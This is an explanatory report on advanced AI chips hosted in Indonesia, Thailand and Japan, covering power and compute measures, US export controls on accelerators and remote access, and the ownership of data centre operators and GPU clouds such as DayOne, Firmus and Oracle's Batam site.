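# Hosting advanced AI chips in Indonesia, Thailand and Japan: growth, ownership and regulation

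## What it means to host advanced AI chips

Accelerators are computer chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, which are buildings that house computers and use a lot of electricity. Many of the newer data centres are in countries, including Indonesia, Thailand and Japan, whose own firms did not design the chips and often do not own them. A country hosts a chip when the chip is on its territory and draws power from its grid. A company from a second country may own the chip, a company from a third may use it over the internet, and the United States government claims a say over where it goes.

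### From a chip to a building

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, is essentially a very large table of numbers. To run it, a computer repeatedly multiplies those numbers by the input and adds up the results. An accelerator chip does many thousands of these steps at once, far more than an ordinary processor.

A typical AI server is a metal box that holds eight accelerators, together with ordinary processors, memory and network ports. Technicians bolt the servers into racks, which are cabinets about two metres tall. In some of Nvidia's later designs, the whole rack is one machine. The GB200 NVL72, for example, links 72 accelerators so tightly that software can treat them almost as a single chip. A cluster is a group of racks on a fast network, so that all their accelerators can work on the same job. Training a large model takes a cluster because the work is split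 among many accelerators, which must constantly swap results. One slow link delays the rest, so the racks stand close together in one hall.

Hosting advanced AI chips takes a lot of electricity. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator released in 2022, draws up to 700 watts, and an eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW). A thousand such servers need about 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the average consumption of 8,500 American homes. That figure is the IT load, the power available to the computers. Nearly all of it turns into heat, so the building needs additional power for cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy the computers use. At a PUE of 1.25, which is good for a tropical site, the thousand servers require nearly 13 MW from the grid.

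Power is also slow to arrange. In July 2026, the bank JPMorgan estimated that getting a data centre connected and running takes around three years in Malaysia and four on average in Thailand, Gupta reports in *Malaysia’s data centre pipeline beats neighbours, but Singapore will keep premium status*. A site that already has a power connection is therefore valuable, whoever ends up using it.

### Five parties behind one cluster

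A building lasts for decades, while an accelerator may be out of date in five years or so. They are different investments, and different companies tend to make them. Suppose that the thousand servers above stand in an industrial estate outside Bangkok. Five parties, from five countries, could be behind them:

- The landowner or developer holds the site and often arranges the permits and the grid connection. Here it is a Thai company that runs the estate.
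- The data centre operator runs the building, its power and its cooling, and may own none of the chips inside. Here it is a Singaporean firm, which charges for each kilowatt it supplies.
- The owner of the chips bought the servers, often with borrowed money. Here it is a Japanese GPU cloud, meaning a company that owns or leases accelerators and rents out their use.
- The tenant uses the accelerators under contract. Here it is a company registered in Malaysia, whose engineers log in from Kuala Lumpur and may never see the building.
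- The tenant's ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership. The Malaysian tenant belongs to a holding company, and the holding company belongs to a group with its headquarters in China.

The land lease and the power contract do not have to name the tenant or its parent company, so Thai officials could know the site well without knowing that a Chinese group is using it.

In practice, one company often fills several roles. A hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google) may own the land, the building and the chips, and use some of the computing power itself. Operators and tenants also team up early. Capacity Media's *Singapore to free up 300MW for data centres* lists a consortium of AirTrunk, which builds and runs data centres, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, among the winners of a round of Singaporean permits in July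 2023.

### Total processing performance

A count of chips is a poor measure of a cluster, since a new accelerator can do many times the work of an old one. The United States government uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), or BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, defined it this way in its chip rule of that year:

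$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one and takes more work to multiply, so it counts for more. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together. If it can work at several bit lengths, the highest result is used.

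Take the H100. Nvidia rates it at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Data sheets normally count a multiply-and-add step as two operations already, so it only remains to multiply by 8, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip does half as many operations and the answer comes out the same. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, for calculations in which the chip can skip over zeros. BIS does not count that one.)

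The main threshold in the 2023 rule is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A weaker chip, with a TPP of 1,600 or more, falls into the same category if its performance density, roughly its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a manufacturer could sell smaller chips just under the limit and leave the buyer to wire more of them together. The controls also cover any computer that contains such a chip, such as a server with an H100 inside.

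A cluster's TPP is the sum of the TPPs of its chips. The 8,000 H100s outside Bangkok total about 127 million, and the newest American rule sets its limit on renting in the same unit. TPP is a theoretical peak, though, and doesn't account for how quickly a chip gets data from its memory or from other chips. In practice, that speed often determines how much of the peak a job can use.

### Why American law covers a chip in Bangkok

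The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In October 2022 it began to restrict sales of advanced accelerators to China, arguing that they would help China modernise its military, and it tightened those restrictions in 2023. Exporters must apply for a licence to make a controlled shipment, and BIS can refuse it. The rules depend on the buyer's ownership as well as the destination. BIS applies its stricter treatment to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, including a Chinese group's subsidiary in Bangkok.

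BIS's rules can apply to a chip that has never been in America. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* gives four ways in which an item can come under them. The item may be of US origin, or someone may export it from the United States. It may also be a foreign product with more than a set share of American content, generally 25%, or the "direct product" of certain American technology or production equipment. The last of these, the foreign direct product principle, matters most for AI chips. If a foreign factory makes something from an American design, with American design software or on American machines, the United States can control it much as if an American factory had made it. An H100, for example, is designed in California and made by TSMC in Taiwan, partly on American equipment, before another factory builds it into a server that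 is flown to Bangkok. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* calls even the principle's basic form "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction".

That reach has limits. BIS writes separate direct product rules for different classes of goods and destinations, so a chip that depends on American technology may still need no licence for a particular shipment. A Thai-owned company in Bangkok, or an Indonesian one in Jakarta, needed no licence on account of its location until 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule added both countries to the list. BIS also has no police powers in Thailand, but a company that breaks its rules risks fines and losing access to American chips and software. Losing that access would put most GPU clouds out of business.

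The older controls also left remote access open, so Chinese companies that could not buy accelerators could rent them in data centres outside China, including in Southeast Asia, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The November 2026 rule restricts large-scale renting of this kind everywhere and can require authorisation even for chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

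### Why the demand came to these countries

Chinese tenants are one source of the region's demand, and the shortage of room in Singapore, long Southeast Asia's data centre hub, is another. Singapore had more than 70 working data centres in 2021, according to the then trade minister's answer to parliament, *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (Gan, 2022). They used an estimated 7% of the country's electricity, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore lifts data center moratorium but sets conditions*, and 96% of that electricity came from natural gas. Growth was also speeding up. Over five years, 768 MW of new capacity was approved on industrial state land, up from 307 MW in the previous five, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres*. In 2019 the government told the industry that it would temporarily stop releasing state land for data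 centres and hold back new ones on state land already in use. The pause lasted three years, and its purpose was to study how the growth "could be managed sustainably", according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *MCI's response to PQ on advancements in Data Centre efficiency* (2024).

Since then Singapore has rationed new data centre capacity. A pilot round in 2022 led to awards totalling 80 MW in July 2023. In May 2024 the government promised at least 300 MW more over the next few years, plus 200 MW for operators using green energy, on top of an existing 1.4 GW, according to the Economic Development Board (EDB) in *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third*. The terms of the second round, in EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025), require a PUE of 1.25 or better and at least half the power from listed green sources. The round drew more than 20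 proposals. Four operators won 50 MW each in August 2026, and the authorities will consider whether to hold another round in 18 to 24 months, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026). Young (2026) notes in *Singapore plays premium data centre game as Johor, Batam take on scale* that 50 MW is modest for a large AI campus.

Scarcity raises rents. Singapore's are US$330 to US$475 per kilowatt a month, more than double those in Sydney or Northern Virginia, according to the JPMorgan note that Gupta reports. At those rates, the owner of the thousand H100 servers would pay US$3.4 million to US$4.8 million a month for space and power. Building costs average US$12 million per megawatt in Singapore and US$7 million in Malaysia.

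Most of Singapore's overflow has gone to Johor, the Malaysian state across a one-kilometre causeway. In 2024 the research firm BMI counted 2,500 MW under construction in markets near Singapore, 1,800 MW of it in Johor, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore lays the groundwork for smart data center growth*. JPMorgan now puts Malaysia's pipeline at nearly 13 gigawatts, more than those of Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore combined, although some of those projects may never be built. Gupta (2026), in *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*, reports a projection that data centres will use nearly 31% of Malaysia's available energy capacity by 2035. If growth in Johor slows, some of the demand will presumably move to other sites nearby.

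Batam, an Indonesian island up to an hour from Singapore by ferry, is the obvious candidate. Several submarine cables serve it, and an executive of BW Digital, a Singapore-based company building there, told CNA's *Batam seeks to boost digital economy with data centres and IT training* that the delay on the line to Singapore is under two milliseconds, so the site can work "almost as an extension of Singapore". The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible over such a short distance. Batam's data centre industry is still small. The island's main data centre zone had nine projects, three of which had finished construction and were just starting to operate.

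Spillover from Singapore explains Thailand less well. Bangkok is some 1,400 km from Singapore and competes in its own right, with more land, its own grid, submarine cables landing on both Thai coasts and a sizeable home market. It is also close enough to China for most services, since light in a fibre covers the 1,700 km or so from Hong Kong in roughly nine milliseconds. Distance hardly matters for training, because the heavy traffic stays inside the cluster. Chinese tenants in Bangkok or Batam gained access to chips that no one could lawfully ship to them at home without a licence, at sites near enough to run without trouble.

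Japan's demand is mainly domestic. It is one of the world's largest economies, and its banks, manufacturers and public bodies want computing close by. The hyperscalers were running data centres around Tokyo and Osaka long before the present boom. The state also pays for part of the growth. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets the government subsidise the supply of goods it regards as critical. It added cloud computing to those goods in December 2022 and has since helped Japanese companies such as Sakura Internet to buy accelerators. Japan is not on the November 2026 rule's list of destinations that need a licence, although the limits on renting to Chinese companies apply there too.

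Hosting these chips raises three questions for the Indonesian, Thai and Japanese governments. The first is how much computing power is in the country, measured in chips and TPP as well as megawatts. The second is who owns and uses it, from the landowner to the tenant's ultimate parent. The third is whose rules apply, since the building is subject to one government's rules and the chips inside may be subject to another's.

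## How to measure the AI computing a country hosts

News reports describe a country's AI computing with at least five kinds of figure: money that companies have pledged, projects that an investment board has approved, power that a utility has contracted to supply, IT load in service, and accelerators installed. A project usually passes through these stages in roughly that order over several years and can stall at any of them. Only the number of installed accelerators measures computing power that exists.

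### From a pledge to an installed chip

The data centre operator Digital Edge has pledged US$4.5 billion for a 500 MW campus in Indonesia, but that sum may not include any chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that sizes data centres from satellite images and permits, estimates in its *Methodology* that an AI data centre costs about US$38 billion per gigawatt of IT load. Servers and networking account for US$26 billion of that, and the building, land and utility works for the other US$12 billion. Digital Edge's pledge comes to US$9 million per megawatt, which is roughly the cost of the building, land and utility works alone. Servers and networking for 500 MW would cost about another US$13 billion, presumably paid by the tenants.

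An investment board's approval means officials have looked at the plan. Thailand's Board of Investment, for example, offers tax breaks to the projects it approves. But the approved value is still the company's own estimate of what it will spend, and adding approvals to pledges may count the same project twice.

A power contract is firmer evidence. PLN Batam, the island's electricity utility, has agreed to supply 511 megavolt-amperes (MVA) to the Singapore-based operator DayOne at the Kabil industrial estate, in phases over 2026 and 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Batam powers ahead as Southeast Asia's emerging hyperscale data center hub* (2026). MVA measures the load on the utility's equipment. The power that does useful work is somewhat less, about 450 MW here, and it has to run the cooling as well as the computers. Data Center Map's *DayOne Kabil Tech Park* still lists the campus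 as planned, so the computers may not be drawing any of this power yet.

IT load in service is the power capacity of halls that are ready for servers. For example, the Japanese telecoms company KDDI opened a 48 MW AI data centre in Sakai, near Osaka, in January 2026 (Caillavet, 2026, *Japan's KDDI Launches Service at 48MW Osaka AI Data Centre*). A hall can open half empty or fill up with ordinary servers, so the figure is only an upper limit on the accelerators inside. Even full halls don't use all their capacity, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80% of it.

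Oracle's site in Batam is the best Indonesian example of measuring installed accelerators. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates that the site has 72 MW of IT load and that its chips, Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, are equivalent to 84,000 H100s. Epoch calculates H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing the total 8-bit performance of a group of chips by that of one H100. An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, so the site's total TPP is at least 1.3 billion. Epoch inferred its estimate from satellite images of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips on sale at the time, not from a count of the servers.

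### Converting megawatts into chips

An accelerator shares the IT load with the rest of its server and with the hall's switches and management machines. Epoch's formula takes account of both:

$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{IT load}}{\text{chip power} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{IT overhead}}$$

For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, Epoch AI sets the server overhead at 1.53 and the IT overhead at 1.14. Each GPU in that rack draws about 1.2 kW, so it accounts for 1.2 × 1.53 × 1.14, or 2.1 kW of IT load. To get the power of the whole site, Epoch multiplies by the peak PUE, the ratio of site power to IT power when the site is running at its maximum. It uses 1.4 for most operators and 1.2 for hyperscalers. At 1.4, each GPU needs 2.9 kW from the grid. A megawatt of IT load therefore runs about 480 of these GPUs, and a megawatt of site power runs about 340.

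Two announcements from mid-2026 imply very different amounts of power per GPU. Firmus (2026), an Australian company that rents out AI computing, is planning a 360 MW campus in Batam that it says will have 170,000 GPUs, or 2.1 kW per GPU. A month later, NVIDIA (2026) announced a 140 MW cluster of 27,500 GPUs for Noetra, a Japanese company with government backing, or 5.1 kW per GPU.

Part of the gap is due to the chips. Noetra's are Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs, which draw roughly 1.8 to 2.3 kW each, depending on how hard the operator runs them. If the overheads are similar to those of the older rack, each Rubin needs 3.1 to 4.0 kW of IT load, still well short of 5.1 kW. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole site needs 4.4 to 5.6 kW per GPU, and 5.1 kW is in the middle of that range. Nvidia calls the 140 MW "data center capacity" without defining the term, but the figure probably includes cooling, in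 which case the IT load is nearer 100 MW.

The 360 MW figure for Batam looks like IT load. It works out to 2.1 kW a chip, which matches the older GB200 rack almost exactly and leaves nothing for cooling. DayOne, Firmus's partner on the campus, also has a 450 MW contract at Kabil, which is 1.25 times 360 MW, a plausible allowance for cooling. However, Firmus does not name the site, so this is a guess.

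It can also be unclear what counts as one GPU. Besides the 72-GPU rack, Nvidia sells a "superchip", the GB200, that joins two GPUs to one ordinary processor. Epoch warns that when the trade press writes of 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips", it usually means 50,000 single GPUs. Noetra's count is clear because its GPUs and processors add up to 382 racks of 72 GPUs each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan's Noetra consortium to build 140MW Rubin AI factory*. The Firmus count is less clear because it covers "AI accelerators" on three Nvidia platforms: Grace-Blackwell (the GB200 generation), Vera-Rubin, and Vera, which is the name of an ordinary processor.

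It is also doubtful that all 170,000 chips are meant for Batam. Firmus's headline gives the campus 170,000 GPUs, but in the text the agreement with Nvidia covers "up to" that number, through 2027 and 2028. The Straits Times' *AI start-up Firmus to build data centre in Batam with Nvidia*, a Bloomberg report, also attaches the number to the agreement. Quartz (2026) wrote that the facility "will house" them, but at 3.1 to 4.0 kW each, the campus's 360 MW would run only 90,000 to 115,000 Rubins. Either most of the chips are the older kind or some of them will go elsewhere. Firmus has other projects in Australia and Singapore.

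Neither power per chip nor chip counts allow a direct comparison between sites that use different chips. Applying Batam's 2.1 kW per GPU to Noetra would give 67,000 GPUs, more than twice the real number. Batam's planned chip count is about six times Noetra's, but its computing power could be less than twice as large. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) counts a B300 as 2.5 H100e, and its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, implies about 8.8 for a Rubin, if that site holds only the two types listed. On those values, Batam's 170,000 older chips come to about 430,000 H100e and Noetra's 27,500 Rubins to about 240,000. Neither cluster is running yet.

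### What counts as frontier-class compute

Frontier-class compute means a group of accelerators large enough to train a model near the current limit of capability. That limit moves, so the size threshold has to be updated. In September 2026, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracked was Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI runs in Memphis, with about 946 MW of IT load. By 6 November, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) ranked an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 has since retaken the lead with 1,246 MW.

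The sites rank differently by H100e than by power. Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100e, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is second with 1.019 million. New Carlisle has 818,000 despite its greater power, because Amazon's chips deliver less computing per watt. The fourth and fifth sites have about 770,000 each. A reasonable threshold for December 2026 is therefore 750,000 H100e, which is about half of Colossus 2's total and just below the fifth-largest site. This is a rule of thumb, because companies can split a training run between sites or use a smaller cluster for longer.

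No site known to be operating in Indonesia, Thailand or Japan comes close to the yardstick. Oracle Batam has 11% of it, which would have made it a leading site two years ago. The largest site in August 2024, Google's data centre in Papillion, Nebraska, had 80,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. KDDI's 48 MW site in Sakai would have about 55,000 H100e if it were filled with B300 chips. AirTrunk is the largest operator in Japan by the count in Baxtel's *Japan Data Center Market*, and its six operating sites total 245 MW, enough for 280,000 H100e if they were all filled with B300s. The five largest sites in Epoch's ranking are all American. Matching the yardstick with B300s takes about 660 MW, and a site of that size would be hard to miss in satellite images.

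The planned sites are harder to judge. The table shows how many chips each would hold if its owners filled it with B300s, at 2.2 kW of IT load per chip, or with Rubins, at 3.6 kW. It generously treats the stated power as IT load, except at Tsukuba, where the developer's figure is for total power and the table allows for a peak PUE of 1.4. The Tsukuba and Tomakomai figures come from Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Largest Data Center Projects in Japan*, and the figure for SoftBank's Sakai site comes from Data Center Map's *SoftBank Sakai*.

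| Planned site | Stated power | Filled with B300s | Filled with Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, Sakai (Japan) | 150 MW | 170,000 H100e | 370,000 H100e |
| SoftBank, Tomakomai (Japan) | 300 MW | 340,000 H100e | 730,000 H100e |
| Firmus and DayOne, Batam (Indonesia) | 360 MW | 410,000 H100e | 880,000 H100e |
| Digital Edge (Indonesia) | 500 MW | 570,000 H100e | 1.2 million H100e |
| Goodman, Tsukuba (Japan) | 1,000 MW | 810,000 H100e | 1.7 million H100e |

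With Rubin chips, three of the five sites would pass today's frontier-class threshold, and Tomakomai would just miss it. Noetra's cluster, at 240,000 H100e, would reach about a third of the threshold. These results overstate the sites' capability, because several are campuses for many tenants. Firmus's co-chief executive describes Batam as one, and Goodman is a property developer whose customers may want ordinary cloud servers. A campus with enough chips for a frontier training run is frontier-class only if one customer can use most of them at once.

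The threshold will also have risen by the time the planned sites open. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for IT load every ten months. Growth may pause for a while, as Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, expects no site clearly larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. But Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, six times the planned size of the Batam campus. Filled with Rubin chips, it would hold about 5.5 million H100e. No site in the table would reach half of that, 2.7 million.

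### Malaysia, Singapore and the world

Malaysia has a much larger AI computing site than any of the three countries. Its largest tracked site, DayOne's campus at Nusajaya in Johor, has 473 MW of IT load and 584,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026). That is seven times Oracle Batam's capacity, though still below the frontier line. The estimate is uncertain because it relies partly on assumed construction progress. When Epoch last examined the site, in April 2026, four buildings were unfinished and the working ones came to 240 MW and 282,000 H100e. Epoch raised its estimate in October, assuming that the rest would take six months to complete and fill. It does not know who owns the chips.

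Sources also disagree about the same company's capacity. DayOne's *Our Markets* gives 478 MW across its two Johor campuses, while Baxtel's *Malaysia Data Center Market* lists 226.5 MW in operation. Some of the difference may come from the sources' dates, because Johor is growing so fast that a directory a few months old can be off by half. Pipeline figures vary even more. The research firm BMI puts Johor's pipeline at around 5 GW, according to TechNode Global, while JPMorgan puts the pipeline for all of Malaysia at nearly 13 GW.

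Singapore's 1.4 GW covers all its data centres, most of them built for ordinary computing, so it is a poor measure of how many accelerators the country hosts. Total capacity is also a poor measure in Japan, where older data centres in Tokyo are mostly used for other work. The four largest operators listed by Baxtel in Japan have about 660 MW in operation, not far behind the 770 MW of the four largest in Malaysia. Yet *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper on the largest AI systems, describes Japan's share of their total performance as marginal, with about 75% in the United States and 15% in China.

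The sites Epoch tracks worldwide have a total of 13.9 million H100e, according to a copy of its dataset that Globaia (2026) published on 4 September. Epoch estimated that month that its data covered 44% of all AI computing, which implies a world total of about 32 million H100e. Oracle Batam would then have about 0.3% of the world's AI computing, and Nusajaya just under 2%. Epoch's range for its coverage, as of 3 December, is 30 to 79%, so the world total could be between 18 million and 46 million H100e.

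Country totals for Indonesia, Thailand and Japan are less certain than estimates for individual sites. Epoch's estimates of a site's IT load are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, but they cover only the sites it has found. Epoch has the most trouble finding sites under 100 MW, and the working sites in Batam and Sakai are all under 100 MW. Indonesia certainly has more accelerators than Oracle's, but even five times Oracle's number would be only 1 or 2% of the world's AI computing.

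## Data centres and their owners in Indonesia

Indonesia's data centre market developed to serve Jakarta's banks, telecoms companies and internet firms. Rules that keep public-sector and much financial data in the country created steady demand, and foreign cloud companies followed their customers there. Alibaba Cloud opened in Jakarta in 2018, Google Cloud in 2020, Amazon Web Services in late 2021 and Microsoft in 2025. Halls built mainly for accelerators are newer, and most of the big ones are still planned or under construction.

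Lempp (2026), in *Govt eyes Nvidia investment to increase data center capacity*, reports that in July 2026 the senior economy minister put Indonesia's capacity at 580 MW and the target at 1.3 GW. The 580 MW figure is plausible. According to CNA, Jakarta has about 99 data centres, more than any other Indonesian city. Even if they accounted for all 580 MW, they would average less than 6 MW each, a normal size for halls that serve banks and websites. Oracle's 72 MW site in Batam would be about an eighth of the national total.

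The target, which requires another 720 MW, is low compared with what companies have announced. The campus that Firmus and DayOne are planning in Batam would supply 360 MW, and the expansion of one Jakarta site, described below, would add about 370 MW. Those two projects would meet the target even without Digital Edge's 500 MW campus. Either the government expects many of the plans to fail or it drew up the target before the latest ones were announced.

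The minister's cost estimate of about US$1 million per megawatt, or US$720 million in all, is harder to accept. At Epoch AI's rate of US$12 million per megawatt for the building, land and utility works, 720 MW would cost about US$8.6 billion. Adding servers would roughly triple that.

### Jakarta and Batam

Data centres in Greater Jakarta are close to customers and network connections. According to VietnamPlus' *Indonesia attracts fresh data centre investment amid AI boom*, the Japanese company NTT Data opened a 12 MW building there on 3 November 2026 for AI and other heavy computing, with links to more than 240 network providers, cloud platforms and internet exchanges. NTT Data has invested about US$500 million in Indonesian data centres since 2015 and plans to buy more land. Larger projects tend to go to the industrial estates east of the city, in Bekasi and further into West Java, where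 there is more room.

The Jakarta site with the largest expansion plan belongs to KMG, a joint venture between the Indonesian conglomerate Sinar Mas and Korea Investment Real Asset Management. The South Korean company LG CNS finished building the first 30 MW by early November and had customers for all of it before construction ended, according to The Korea Times' *LG CNS completes 30-MW AI data center in Indonesia* (2026). The next phase would bring the site's total capacity to 400 MW.

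LG CNS calls the site an AI data centre, and its power system can supply more than 300 kilowatts to a rack, about 60 times the usual amount. But the first phase uses air cooling, and liquid cooling will come later. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks need liquid cooling, so the first customers will have to install less dense AI servers or ordinary ones. Until the next phase opens, the site may hold far fewer accelerators than one would expect of an AI data centre.

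Batam's main advantage is that it is close to Singapore, but it also offers tax breaks and cheaper land. An executive of the data centre company BW Digital told CNA that the island is less exposed than Jakarta to earthquakes and floods. Most of its data centres are in Nongsa Digital Park, on the north-east coast facing Singapore. Citramas, an Indonesian conglomerate, launched the park in 2018 around an existing film studio, with support from the Indonesian and Singaporean governments, and it became a special economic zone in 2021. DayOne bought land there that year, according to its *About us* page. Other operators in the zone include BW Digital, Gaw Capital, Princeton and NeutraDC, the data centre arm of the state-controlled telecoms company Telkom.

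Baxtel's *DayOne*, a directory page, also lists a "Batam AI Factory" backed by China's Range Intelligent Computing Technology, less than a mile from one of DayOne's buildings. A directory entry is weak evidence of progress, and the project may be only a plan.

Nongsa had attracted 11.38 trillion rupiah (about US$677 million) of data centre investment by 2025, according to the zone's authority. At Epoch AI's rate of US$26 million per megawatt, Oracle's servers in Batam alone would cost about US$1.9 billion. The official total therefore probably leaves out the chips, and with them most of the money in the zone.

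Oracle's servers are probably in DayOne's buildings. DayOne's *Batam, Indonesia Data Center* gives the company's Nongsa campus a total capacity of 72 MW, the same figure that Epoch AI gives for Oracle's site. DayOne developed the campus with the Indonesia Investment Authority (INA), a sovereign wealth fund. If so, an American company owns the largest known group of accelerators in Indonesia, and the Indonesian state has a financial interest in the buildings that house them. Oracle rents out computing over the internet, so its customers could be anywhere.

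DayOne's second campus is at Kabil, an industrial estate elsewhere on the island. Its main attraction is its 450 MW power contract with PLN Batam, which DayOne calls the largest long-term power purchase agreement in Indonesia.

### The Firmus campus in Batam

The biggest AI project in Indonesia with a named builder, chip buyer and start date is the 360 MW campus in Batam that Firmus announced in June 2026. DayOne is constructing the buildings. Firmus, which began in 2019 as a Bitcoin miner in Tasmania, will buy the chips and sell access to them as a cloud service, according to W.Media's *Firmus & DayOne to co-develop 360MW Nvidia AI factory in Batam* (2026). The intended customers are "AI-native" companies, whose main product is AI.

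Nvidia has an unusually large part in the project. Under an eight-year partnership, it will sell chips to Firmus and then take a share of what customers pay to use them. It also owns shares in Firmus and supports the company's credit, which should make lenders more willing to finance the purchase. Firmus calls the arrangement "economic alignment". The arrangement also concentrates risk, because if demand for rented computing falls, Nvidia could lose chip sales and cloud revenue while its Firmus shares lose value, and it might have to honour its credit support.

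Firmus expects to earn US$25 billion to US$30 billion in the first six years from offtake agreements, in which customers commit in advance to buy computing. If all 170,000 accelerators were rented out for every hour of those six years, that would be US$2.80 to US$3.40 per chip per hour, which is a believable price for this generation of chips. But the chips will arrive through 2027 and 2028, so Firmus needs a higher price, or revenue from other sites, to reach its total.

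Firmus is borrowing to pay for the chips. In October it shelved a stock market listing that could have raised US$5.5 billion. By late November it was discussing a debt package of up to about US$4 billion, down from a target of about US$7.5 billion two months earlier, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed AI company Firmus mulls US$1.5 billion bond offering after shelving IPO*. Part of the package may be a US$1.5 billion bond paying around 8%. At Epoch AI's rate, servers and networking for 360 MW would cost about US$9.4 billion, so US$4 billion would equip about 150 MW. Firmus could raise the rest from shareholders or customers, or equip the campus in stages.

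The advertised 170,000 chips are probably meant for the Batam campus, and most of them are probably GB300s, the version of Nvidia's B300 that goes into its 72-GPU racks. The debt under discussion is mainly for GB300s, and at 2.2 kW of IT load each, about 164,000 of them would fill the campus. Nvidia also expects the campus to "scale to" 360 MW and up to 170,000 GPUs.

Firmus has not named a tenant for Batam, but it has large American customers. In September it agreed to supply OpenAI from two data centres in Malaysia, when its only working sites were in Australia and Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre capacity*. Later that month it signed up Meta for capacity at its sites in Southeast Asia, according to CNA's *Meta taps Australia's Firmus for AI computing capacity in Southeast Asia*. Those sites may include Batam.

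The campus was under construction in June, and Firmus planned to open it in the first quarter of 2027. Firmus was still seeking funding for the project in the week after the November 2026 rule took effect. DayOne can construct the buildings and connect them to the grid without an American licence, but Firmus needs one for the GB300s, so the first halls could be ready before Firmus has chips to install.

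### DayOne and its Chinese founder

DayOne is central to AI computing in Batam. It began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data centre operator based in Shanghai, which set it up in Singapore in 2022 to expand outside mainland China. GDS's stake fell from 52.7% to 35.6% in late 2024, when the arm raised US$1.2 billion from new investors. The arm took the name DayOne in January 2025. After another round of fundraising and a share buyback, GDS holds 19.4%, according to The Business Times' *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO*, which describes the prospectus DayOne filed in October 2026.

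DayOne's two largest shareholders are now Coatue, an American investment firm, and Hillhouse, a private equity firm known for investing in Chinese companies. Others include SoftBank's Vision Fund, Boyu Capital and INA. The American financier Ken Griffin is also a backer, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore's DayOne files for US IPO joining data centre rush*.

DayOne is formally a Singaporean company, but its link to China is stronger than its Chinese shareholder's 19.4% stake suggests. William Huang, the chairman and chief executive of GDS, was also chairman of DayOne in February 2026, according to Mingtiandi's *Indonesia sovereign fund lifts DayOne Data Centres capital raise*. DayOne also depends on Chinese customers. In the first half of 2026, 69.2% of its revenue came from one technology company, which the prospectus doesn't name but describes as having a leading short-form video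 platform. The description fits ByteDance. The prospectus also gives two facts relevant to American regulators' view of DayOne: the US Department of War has designated two of its customers as "Chinese military companies", and 87% of its revenue comes from Malaysia. Most of its Chinese business is therefore probably in Johor, not Batam.

INA invested in DayOne itself as well as in the Nongsa campus. In January, DayOne (2026) named INA among the backers of a funding round then worth over US$2 billion, which later grew to US$4.5 billion. As a shareholder, the Indonesian state can learn more about DayOne's business than an ordinary regulator could, but DayOne's tenants have no obligations to INA.

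### The telecoms companies' chips

Indonesia's telecoms companies were the first local firms to buy accelerators in quantity. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which Qatar's Ooredoo and Hong Kong's CK Hutchison jointly control, did so partly through its subsidiary Lintasarta. In 2024 Lintasarta launched GPU Merdeka ("independence"), a GPU cloud for Indonesian businesses and public bodies. Indosat also owned about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in Jakarta that a Shanghai company was to use, according to a Wall Street Journal report of November 2025. At 2.5 H100e each, they come to less than 6,000 H100e, or 7% of Oracle's total in Batam.

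Indosat no longer owns all the buildings it relies on. In 2022 it and Lintasarta put data centres into BDx Indonesia, a joint venture with BDx, an operator owned by the American investment firm I Squared Capital. BDx Indonesia runs them and plans a large AI campus at Jatiluhur, in West Java. Indosat can therefore own the chips while an American-backed operator runs the building, much as in Batam.

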